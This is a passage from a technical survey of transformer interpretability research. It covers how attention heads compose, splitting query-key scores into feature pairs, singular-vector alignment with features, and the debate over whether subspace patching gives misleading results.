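Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses the components they found. They defined an *inhibition score* as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the earlier occurrence of the wrong name. Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

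They also did the reverse, keeping only one component in each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 when they kept the components chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. So how strongly a head writes along a direction is a poor guide to whether the mover head uses it.

In another experiment, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the direction that its chosen component writes. For head 8.10, a negative multiple made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and a positive one made it avoid the second. The replacement contained nothing from the prompt, so the direction must encode the name's position, not the name itself. Components without this role did not have the same effect. The mover head's attention therefore depends on a small subspace, although the test does not show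 that nothing else affects it.

The researchers then took the inhibition subspaces' values from a minimally different prompt. This removed 97.5% of the average difference between the two names' logits, leaving the model nearly undecided on average, and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this task achieved 111.5% and 45.1%, and their baseline −8% and 0%. (Subspace patching can create effects of its own, so these figures alone don't prove that the model normally uses the directions.)

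A harder task shows how much the channel can hold. The prompt lists some objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the top components of three inhibition heads together, which gave them a three-dimensional space where different regions directed the mover head to different positions in the list. With around nine or ten objects in the list, the regions became small and began to break up.

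Setting the components to a region suited to the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experimenters used the correct answer's position to choose the region, so the gain shows what the mover head can respond to but not whether the model can find the right region by itself. The results also show that signals within a subspace can interfere with one another even without interference from outside it.

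### A map of all head pairs

Talking Heads started from known circuits. Wang instead scored every possible connection in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. These connections also involve neurons and embeddings, but the table covers only pairs of heads, which are the most relevant here. It gives the shares of pairs whose squared score is at least two standard deviations above or below the random average.

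| Model | Key composition: above / below | Query composition: above / below | Value composition: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of each model's pairs are this far from chance. In randomly initialised models, only 4% to 6% are, so training causes the departure from chance.

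Two heads can score "far from chance" and still be only weakly connected. For two heads that each use 64 directions equally, the standard deviation of $C^2$ is only about 2% of its average, so a squared score 4% above the average counts as far from chance. If each head concentrates on ten directions, the squared score must be about 28% above the average. The random baseline also treats all directions of the stream alike. If most heads mainly use the same few directions, most pairs will overlap more than chance even when no two heads have adapted to each other.

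Pairs that score below chance have subspaces that are closer to orthogonal than random ones, taking the singular values into account. In the two Pythia models with training checkpoints, high key and query scores were widespread within 1,000 steps, while low scores became common later and kept spreading during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes a similar change in a two-layer model, where the future induction heads' key-composition scores with unrelated first-layer heads dropped late in training. This is consistent with models learning to keep some information away from heads that don't need it, but the scores don't show why the change happened.

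To find exceptional pairs, Wang compared each score with scores for the same kind of composition at the same distance between layers. In GPT-2 small, this selected 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. Head 4.11 had the highest key-composition score with each of the five main induction heads, so the map recovered this known link without using any text.

A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five groups, one of which had 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Wang tested this group on blocks of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The *induction gain* is the average loss on the first block minus the loss on the repeat. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing random sets with as many heads in each layer as this group removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%.

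The test is less clear in some other models. In GPT-Neo, freezing random sets of heads outside the group destroyed a median of 63.5% of the gain. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is a weak guide to any particular circuit. But freezing random sets of the same size from outside the group destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the group itself.

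### The plane that induction depends on

Wang also looked for directions that many heads use. The method scores each direction by summing its squared composition scores with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the embedding matrices. It takes the top ten orthogonal directions and selects the two that align most with position compared with how much they align with token identity. Wang took the position directions from the weights for GPT-2, but estimated them from activations for the Pythia models because those use rotary encoding.

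The two selected directions span a plane. Deleting this plane from the input of every layer and from the final output removed 82% to 96% of the induction gain in six models. The table compares this with the effect of deleting other planes. The brackets show the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Deleted plane | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-160m | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
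|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected plane | 92.3% (+1.6) | 82.5% (+3.4) | 81.8% (+1.3) | 95.8% (+8.1) | 85.9% (+9.7) | 89.5% (+8.6) |
| Directions of largest activation variance | 87.4% (+7.0) | 88.5% (+7.7) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 84.5% (+8.2) |
| Two largest coordinates | 57.5% (+4.2) | 71.2% (+5.1) | −19.0% (+1.8) | 35.4% (+2.4) | 83.5% (+6.9) | 36.5% (+8.4) |
| Main position directions | 31.3% (+0.4) | 2.3% (+0.1) | 2.0% (+0.0) | 32.1% (+4.2) | 87.9% (+6.5) | 68.1% (+9.3) |
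| Random plane | 0.2% (+0.1) | 1.3% (+0.1) | 0.1% (+0.0) | 3.0% (+0.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

The random planes are a weak control because a random plane contains very little of a typical token's vector, so deleting it should do little harm. The other planes are better comparisons, and deleting some of them destroys more induction than deleting the selected one. Position matters to the selection at least in Pythia-160m, where deleting the two directions with the highest total scores, regardless of position, destroyed only 46% of the gain. Wang left out GPT-Neo because deleting even random planes destroyed 60% to 98% of its gain.

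The rise in loss on ordinary text is a bigger concern. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves the Pythia models almost unable to predict text. It is unsurprising that they also stop doing induction. The effect is more specific to induction in GPT-2, although even a rise of 1.3 nats multiplies perplexity by 3.7. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the random first block barely changed, while the loss on the repeat rose from 0.25 to 11.89, so copying stopped.

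This doesn't show that the plane carries the record of the previous token that induction heads match against. Two dimensions are too few to identify that token reliably among 50,000. The deletion could instead disrupt the position information that previous-token heads need, or remove a component that many heads use for other purposes. Deleting a large part of the vector also changes how much normalisation scales the rest.

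### Why weights do not settle what a model uses

Wang describes the map as showing potential connections, not how much information passes through them. Head 4.11 scores higher than any other head in key composition with all five induction heads, but freezing it alone destroyed only 1.9% of the induction gain. Freezing all 25 non-induction heads in the group destroyed 72.9%. Other heads can therefore probably compensate when 4.11 is frozen, so the small effect of freezing it alone doesn't show that the connection is normally unused.

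Merullo and colleagues found a similar case in which one component of head 8.3 had the strongest score with mover head 9.9, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 appears to have another function, because it attends to words that could plausibly come next. After the word "eating", for example, it attends much more to an earlier food than to an earlier drink. Adding a multiple of the component's direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to such words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. Two heads can therefore have a real connection that plays no role in the task a researcher is testing.

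On average, the weights carry information about which connections the model uses. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their combined scores with the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000, about 2.7% of all neurons. This removed 19.5% of the induction gain, while freezing random sets matched by layer removed 0.1%. Freezing only the top 100 had almost no effect, so the ranking is more useful for finding a population of neurons than for identifying individual connections.

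The weights don't fully predict how heads are used, partly because the formula omits attention weights and inputs, which vary from text to text. If an earlier head's output never varies along a direction, the head has no effect through that direction. The score also covers only direct connections between heads, but an MLP layer between them can read a message and write it elsewhere. For rotary models, Merullo and colleagues considered query and key scores impossible to calculate cleanly. Wang calculates them for Pythia from the unrotated $W_{QK}$, which in general gives the exact pairing only when the query and key are at the same position.

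The score also leaves out the shared scale factor that Menary and colleagues analysed. In the earlier two-token example, suppose a previous head wrote the identity parts of $A$ and $B$. The later head's $W_K$ maps these parts to zero, so the key-composition score is zero, but under Pre-Norm they can still reverse the order of the two attention scores. A head compares keys from several tokens, which have different scale factors. Wang's argument that the scale factor does not affect the ranking of connections into a given reader, because it multiplies all of them equally, is therefore correct only for one token.

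### Shared subspaces and private channels

In a private channel, one head writes to a subspace and one later head reads it. If every head in GPT-2 small used all 64 of its dimensions, the 12 heads in a single layer would already fill the 768-dimensional residual stream. The model's 144 heads could therefore have private channels only if each used a few of its dimensions, as the inhibition heads seem to do.

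The induction circuit looks more like a broadcast, since head 4.11 can write to all five induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that heads 4.11 and 4.7 have high scores with many later heads. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that the relevant previous-token and induction heads share one low-rank subspace. Exchanging $W_{QK}$ among the induction heads, or $W_{OV}$ among the previous-token heads, did not significantly reduce the probabilities of the correct predictions. Removing the shared subspace from the attention calculation had the opposite effect on accuracy from keeping only that subspace.

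Heads don't always share subspaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared heads within one layer and found that those involved in previous-token behaviour overlapped slightly in what they read for copying but wrote to largely different subspaces. The paper calls these effects weak, and the comparison doesn't show whether later heads read those subspaces separately.

A later head can still read a subspace independently when several heads write to it, as long as they write the same kind of information in the same format. For example, if several heads write the previous token's identity this way, a later head can read that subspace and ignore the rest of the stream, whichever head supplied the information. But if two heads write different kinds of information along the same direction at the same token, one adding $a$ and the other $b$, every later head receives $a + b$, and no choice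 of $W_K$ can recover $a$ from that direction alone. The composition scores would be identical in both cases, so a researcher has to record what each head writes on real text to tell them apart.

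## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Comparing weight matrices shows which heads could pass information to one another, but not why a head attended to a particular token in a text. To explain this, researchers split the head's attention score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query token and one in the key token.

### What the split depends on

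The score $x^\top W_{QK}\, y$ is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in each token's vector when the other vector is fixed. Any way of writing the two vectors as sums therefore also splits the score. Suppose a method writes each vector as a constant, a sum of active features, and an error for whatever the features miss:

$$x = c_x + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + e_x, \qquad y = c_y + \sum_j \beta_j f_j + e_y$$

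Multiplying this out gives the terms $\alpha_i \beta_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ from the interference calculation, one for every pair of features, plus terms that involve a constant or an error. If each token has 50 active features, there are 2,500 feature pairs and 204 other terms.

The terms always add up to the score, whether or not the features are the ones the model uses. Suppose a key token has the vector $(1, 1)$ and the query reads the first coordinate, so the score is 1. If the list of features is $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the whole score is assigned to $(1, 0)$, but if the list has only the feature $(1, 1)$, the whole score is assigned to that one. Both lists reproduce the vector perfectly, so getting the correct sum doesn't show which features the model uses.

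Small reconstruction errors also matter more than they seem to. A list of features that captures 90% of a vector's squared length leaves an error 32% as long as the vector, and a head may read mainly from that error.

Under Pre-Norm, the score also contains each token's shared scale factor, so it splits into a plain sum only if the researcher holds these factors at their observed values. In the earlier two-token example, a head that reads only position gives the token $A = (1, 0, 0, 2)$ a normalised score of 0.447. The split assigns all of this to position and none to identity, but deleting the identity part would shorten the vector and raise the score to 1. A feature can therefore influence the score even when the split assigns it a contribution of zero.

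### Attribution with learned features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features from sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Their earlier *attribution graphs* traced how features affect later features, but took the attention weights as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph showed that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. The new method, *QK attribution*, works as follows:

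1. Find the heads that carry the influence of one feature on another. If the source feature has activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and the target feature has $a_t$ and $v_t$, a head's share is $a_s a_t\, (v_t^\top W_O W_V v_s)$ times its attention weight between the two tokens.
2. For each important head, pass the feature directions through a linear version of the normalisation step and compute every term of the score.
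3. Sort the terms by size and look up what the features in the largest ones stand for.
4. Strengthen or weaken those features in the heads' queries or keys alone, and record how the attention and the output change.

The first step is the reason for having features at every layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses four layers can pass through any one of the 12 heads or bypass them all at each layer, which gives $13^4 = 28{,}561$ routes. With features at every layer, each link crosses only one attention layer, but links through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the text being analyzed.

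In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that copied the name appeared to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, so they suspect that later heads had been compensating.

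The analysis also covered the heads that had earlier carried "Aunt" to the token "Sally". The main terms in these heads' scores paired "first name" features in the query with "title before a name" features in the key. This differs from the textbook previous-token head, which uses position alone. But the analysis left out the effects of position, so it doesn't show that these heads ignore position.

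The model uses a different mechanism to answer "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers didn't find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

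In a multiple-choice question, the query's constant term paired with a "correct answer" feature in the keys, so the heads tended by default to attend to correct answers. Features that signal a multiple-choice setting strengthened this tendency. The researchers couldn't fully trace where the "correct answer" feature came from, because error terms hid the inputs it received from other tokens.

The method explains individual scores, but attention depends on how the scores of different tokens compare. If a head tends to attend to names, that tendency can add a large term to the score of every name, but softmax cancels this term when dividing attention among the names. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for each competing token, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the terms that kept attention away from the other tokens.

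### Tracing a circuit with singular vectors

The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ gives a much shorter list, with at most 64 terms for a head of width 64. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* uses these terms to trace the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the name of its indirect object. It includes the biases by appending a constant 1 to each token's vector.

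To separate signal from noise, the method discards the largest possible set of terms whose sum is zero or negative. This leaves the largest positive terms, usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three. The method measures how much each earlier head wrote along the directions in these terms, multiplying the head's output by the token's observed scale factor. It keeps the smallest group of heads that supplies 70% of the total and repeats the procedure from each of them.

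The trace started from three mover heads and used 256 prompts. Its most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 reachable heads that an earlier study had identified. A trace that used the whole residual vectors missed most of the known heads. Removing the signal from a single connection usually made the model worse at choosing the right name, and adding the signal a second time usually made the model better. These changes hardly altered the residual vectors, whose cosine similarity with the originals was generally above 0.999.

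A small number of signal terms is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems. The terms 5, 4, −3 and −4 have similar magnitudes, but the rule keeps only the 5 because the other three add up to −3. Even 64 random terms can look sparse. If they come from one normal distribution and their total is one of its own standard deviations above zero, the four or five largest are enough to reach that total.

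The previous-token head 4.11 shows why the discarded terms can matter. It mostly used a single term, $\sigma\,(u \cdot x)(v \cdot y_t)$, in which the query contributes only the multiplier $u \cdot x$. That term alone ranks the keys in the same order for every query with a positive multiplier. But a previous-token head has to score a different key highest at every position, so the ranking presumably also depends on other terms. The paper notes that negative terms help determine when a head doesn't attend to a token.

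### Why singular vectors and features can differ

Features are directions that the model learned, and they can overlap. A head's singular vectors are orthogonal by definition, so when the head matches overlapping features, its singular vectors can't all be features.

The earlier pair $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ shows what happens. Suppose a head should give a score of 1 if the query and key contain the same feature, and 0 if they contain different ones. The matrix that does this exactly is

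$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 2.5 and 0.625. The first singular vector points along $f_1 - f_2$ and the second along $f_1 + f_2$, so they are 63 and 27 degrees away from the line of each feature. The decomposition splits the scores like this:

| Feature in query | Feature in key | First singular term | Second singular term | Score |
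|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A single match appears as two equal contributions, and a mismatch appears as two that cancel, even though the head works correctly. The two singular directions together still span the correct subspace.

Even when features are orthogonal, a head's singular vectors may not line up with them. If the head matches two features equally strongly, its two singular values are equal, and any pair of perpendicular axes in the features' plane is a valid choice of singular vectors.

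### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when the two coincide. They add an attention head to the toy model of superposition and train it together with the features. The head has to reproduce attention weights computed from target scores

$$\ell(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, \alpha_i \beta_j$$

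where $T_{ij}$ sets how strongly feature $i$ in the query should attend to feature $j$ in the key.

Without an attention head, 20 features in ten dimensions formed ten pairs of opposite directions. When the researchers added a head that had to match a single pair of features, those two features became orthogonal to all the others. The head's matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs, and all 40 features lined up with singular vectors. The result held for different head widths, text lengths and random seeds, but failed when features were active less than about 4% of the time, because the matching pairs rarely occurred.

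Feature pairs with higher target scores aligned with their singular vectors first. In one run with four pairs, the first singular vector reached its feature after about 1,500 steps. The second settled at around 4,000 steps, and the feature it was matching then moved too. Every experiment with several pairs gave each pair a different target score, which avoids the ambiguity of equal singular values.

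The first theorem in the paper covers a head that should respond only to feature $x_1$ in the query and $y_1$ in the key, with all features fixed. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the possible features of the two tokens, training leads to

$$W_{QK} = \alpha\, \big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_X = XX^\top, \quad \Sigma_Y = YY^\top$$

The singular vectors are therefore *whitened* features, corrected for their overlap with other features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features themselves.

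For the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ above, whitening $f_1$ gives $(1, -0.75)$, the same reader that isolated $f_1$ exactly in the earlier example. This reader is 37 degrees from $f_1$ and at right angles to $f_2$. So a singular vector may show the direction a head reads along rather than the direction in which the model stores the feature. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ recovers the stored direction, but only if the researcher already knows the features.

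The proof assumes part of this result. The formal version defines the target attention using the whitened directions, then shows that training recovers that target. When features outnumber dimensions, there may be no matrix that gives one pair a score of 1 and all other pairs 0. The whitened matrix is the least-squares approximation to those scores, but the theorem doesn't show that it is also the best choice under softmax. The toy experiments are better evidence on this point because they train on the original targets.

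A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment if the features are almost evenly spread. When both sides are equally uneven, its bound is informative only if the unevenness is at most about 0.11. The researchers measured unevenness between 10 and 55 for sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, so the theorem doesn't cover that model.

They therefore froze the toy features and stretched them along one random direction by similar amounts. The average cosine between each feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is a weaker match than the number suggests, because even a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors in ten dimensions. Correcting for the whitening improved the match considerably.

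### Why attended features become orthogonal

The third theorem fixes a head whose first singular vectors already match one pair of features and lets a second pair move. The training objective penalizes overlap between the two key features. If the head can reach its lowest possible attention error while these features are orthogonal, then they are orthogonal in every optimal solution. This result follows largely from the penalty, but the penalty represents a real pressure in the toy model, where overlapping features are harder to reconstruct.

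In the toy model, the features a head matches can have dimensions to themselves, while the remaining features share the rest. Trained language models have less room for this. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched only three pairs of features, and no two heads shared any, they would match 864 features in total, too many to all be orthogonal in a 768-dimensional residual stream.

A head can also have more pairs to match than its width allows. Franco and colleagues tested heads of width 5 with up to ten pairs. The pairs with the highest target scores each kept their own singular vector, and the least important ones all shared the last. The head can't distinguish pairs that share a vector. If it should match $A$ with $a$ and $B$ with $b$, it may also give a high score to $A$ with $b$. Most singular vectors still corresponded to one feature, so the failure was concentrated in the vector with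 the smallest singular value.

In a small test with four pairs of features, the singular vectors of the unrotated matrix still matched the features when the model used rotary encoding, even for a pair whose target score varied with distance. The model placed that pair in the coordinates that rotate at the matching frequency, and the others in coordinates that rotate slowly.

### Tests in GPT-2 and Pythia

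Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Franco and colleagues test indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular terms should account for the attention. Softmax ignores any amount that all candidates' scores share, so they remove it by splitting *relative attention*, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other candidates.

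They measure how concentrated the $n$ terms $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are with

$$S = \frac{\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\big)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}$$

which is 1 if all terms are equally large and $1/n$ if only one is non-zero. In the name-completion heads of Pythia-160M, $S$ fell during training, as it had in the toy model. It did not fall when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The concentration therefore isn't simply due to a few large singular values, and some of the largest terms in fact came from the smallest ones. Not every head became strongly concentrated.

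By the end of training, one to four singular terms were typically enough to reach a head's relative attention. The count was also small for most heads in GPT-2 small on 128 prompts. In these counts, positive terms can offset negative ones, as in the circuit trace, so the comparison with rotated vectors is stronger evidence than the counts are.

Even a clear concentration doesn't prove that singular vectors are features. If a head's matrix has rank 1, its score always has exactly one term, but the query direction could be the sum of two orthogonal features, 45 degrees from each. Franco and colleagues also mention the possibility that some singular vectors follow directions over-represented among features in general. They leave direct comparisons with features in real models to other work.

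### Comparing tokens that match with tokens that don't

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need neither a learned list of features nor the singular vectors of the weights. They choose a property and collect queries $q$ along with keys $k$ that do or don't match them in that property. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

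For example, let $q = (a, b)$, let the matching key be $(a, c)$ and the non-matching key $(-a, c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent random signs. The products that involve $b$ or $c$ average to zero. The product of the first coordinates averages 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others, so

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dimension of the property is the number of non-zero singular values, here 1, and the corresponding singular vectors span its subspace in the queries and in the keys. On real data, Lee and colleagues count the singular values whose squares make up 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

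They tested this on single heads that had to use two hidden variables to pick the right item out of 16. When the variables' total dimension was less than the head's width of 8 or 16, the method recovered the dimension of each. Swapping both variables' coordinates between two items' keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct dimensions.

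The first test on Llama 3.1-8B Instruct used three heads that select list items of a requested category. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, $\Delta C$ had rank 1 each time. This says little about how the model represents categories. Each $\Delta C$ uses queries for a single category, and if their remaining variation is unrelated to the keys, then

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{no match}]\big)^\top$$

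which has rank 1 whatever the data are. The intervention is more informative. Exchanging two keys' coordinates in the five-dimensional subspace for all the categories moved much more attention than exchanging them in a random subspace of the same size. But it did not move all of it, so the heads also use something else.

The second test used texts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. A model can find the answer by the object's place in the order or by its identity. In the heads that Lee and colleagues examined, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. The queries varied in these properties, so the formula doesn't force a rank of 1. Swapping only the order coordinates or only the identity coordinates moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates in random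 subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers ran the same kinds of intervention on categories and boxes in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

They also split individual scores into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another, a disagreement that could be easy to miss in the final attention weights. If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one the researcher removes first. The method can only find properties that someone has thought to test.

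### Several functions in one head

The box experiment shows that one head can use two kinds of information at once. Kamath and colleagues found a similar case in a text where "Aunt Mary Sue" appears first and "Aunt Mary" later. The "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, while "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query matched features of the same kind in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", made no strong contribution. The heads therefore tested for the two matches in parallel and added the results.

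Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, look for such functions along singular directions. They give each direction of a head or MLP matrix a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the query-key matrix becomes

$$\sum_i m_i\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Training then lowers as many of these weights as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. On tasks with names, pronouns and years, a small share of the directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues report that mover heads, which earlier studies had treated as having one function, have several overlapping functions along different directions. They found some directions hard to interpret. In the pronoun task, changing the strength of single directions controlled whether the model preferred "he" or "she". This result concerns what components write to the output, not where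 heads attend.

A singular value decomposition can't show that two functions within a head are independent, because it has no mixed terms by construction. In the example with overlapping features, it split a single match into two terms that look like separate functions. The absence of mixed pairs in the "Mary Sue" text is better evidence of independence, because the feature-based split allows mixed pairs to be large.

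## Patching and erasing a subspace

Splitting an attention score into parts doesn't show that the model uses those parts, so researchers usually test a subspace by changing it and observing the output. They either replace its content with that from another input or remove it. Both methods can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace.

### How subspace patching works

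An experimenter runs the model on a base input and a source input. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the vectors at the same place in the two runs, and let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. *Subspace patching* along a unit direction $d$ changes the base vector to

$$h_b + (d \cdot \Delta)\, d$$

The new vector has the source's component along $d$ and the base's component in every direction orthogonal to $d$. Patching a larger subspace adds one such term for each of its orthogonal axes. *Whole-state patching* replaces $h_b$ with $h_s$.

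The subspaces in earlier sections came from weight matrices or from the statistics of activations. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the subspace from the model's output instead:

1. The researcher chooses a variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence, and works out what the model should answer if only that variable changed.
2. DAS starts with a random direction, patches it from source to base, and compares the model's answer with the expected one.
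3. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to bring the two answers closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The researcher tests the learned direction on new pairs of inputs. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the expected answer.

If the patch produces the expected answers, researchers usually infer that the subspace carries the variable and that the model reads it there.

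### A patch that works through an inactive direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this inference can fail. A patch along $d$ has an effect only if the two inputs differ along $d$ and later components respond to changes along $d$. A single direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions, one that meets the first condition and another that meets the second.

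Let $n$ be a unit direction in the reader's null space along which the inputs differ. Let $r$ be an orthogonal unit direction that the reader responds to, but along which the inputs don't differ. Makelov and colleagues call $n$ disconnected and $r$ dormant. For the mixture $d = (n + r)/\sqrt{2}$, the patch adds

$$(d \cdot \Delta)\, d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n \cdot \Delta)\,(n + r)$$

The reader receives only the part along $r$, which is $\frac{1}{2}(n \cdot \Delta)\, r$. Patching $n$ or $r$ alone would have no effect, because the reader does not read $n$ and both inputs have the same value along $r$.

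The same thing can happen with an attention head. In the earlier two-token example, $W_K$ keeps only position, and a query for position $(1, 0)$ gives $A = (1, 0, 0, 2)$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 0.8. Suppose the first token in the source input is $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, which has the same position as $A$ but a different identity. Patching along $(1, 0, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $A$ into $(0.5, 0, 0, 1.5)$. Its score falls to 0.5, below that of $B$, even without normalisation, whereas replacing the whole vector would have left the score at 1. An experimenter who saw only the subspace patch could conclude that the head reads identity, although $W_K$ maps identity to zero.

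### The name-completion experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the earlier name-completion task. The variable was the order of the two names, which the inhibition heads signal to the mover heads. The researchers trained one DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the hidden activations of that layer's MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

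The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, and its output matrix maps them to 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the activation space is therefore null space, so it contains many disconnected directions. The table shows the share of the logit difference between the two names that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
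|---|---|---|
| All hidden MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its part in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that the mover heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, which cannot affect anything by itself. The name orders differ much more along the null-space part than along the rest. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the derivation. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices had a stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer learned.

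The learned residual direction keeps most of its effect in the corresponding test. No direction in the stream after layer 8 lies in the null space of every later head's query matrix, so the researchers used the combined read subspace of three mover heads. This 192-dimensional subspace contains 91% of the learned direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. The learned direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the mover heads' attention between the names. The researchers computed this second direction as a gradient, assuming that normalisation scales vary little between inputs. Merullo and colleagues compared their inhibition subspaces with the same direction.

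The problem may be common. Makelov and colleagues expect that if one component passes a feature to another through the residual stream, most MLP layers between them will contain a direction like this. They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL, where patching along them changed which fact the model recalled. Those patches stopped working without their null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

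These results could also mean that the directions $(n + r)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(n - r)/\sqrt{2}$ both carry the variable, with opposite effects that normally cancel. A patch along one of them would then reveal a real signal. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair of strong, cancelling signals. They recommend patching the residual stream and checking a direction's role using evidence other than the final answer.

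### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural inputs usually make activations vary partly in the null space of later components, so a direction that describes this variation will normally have a null-space part. They also show that the test can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

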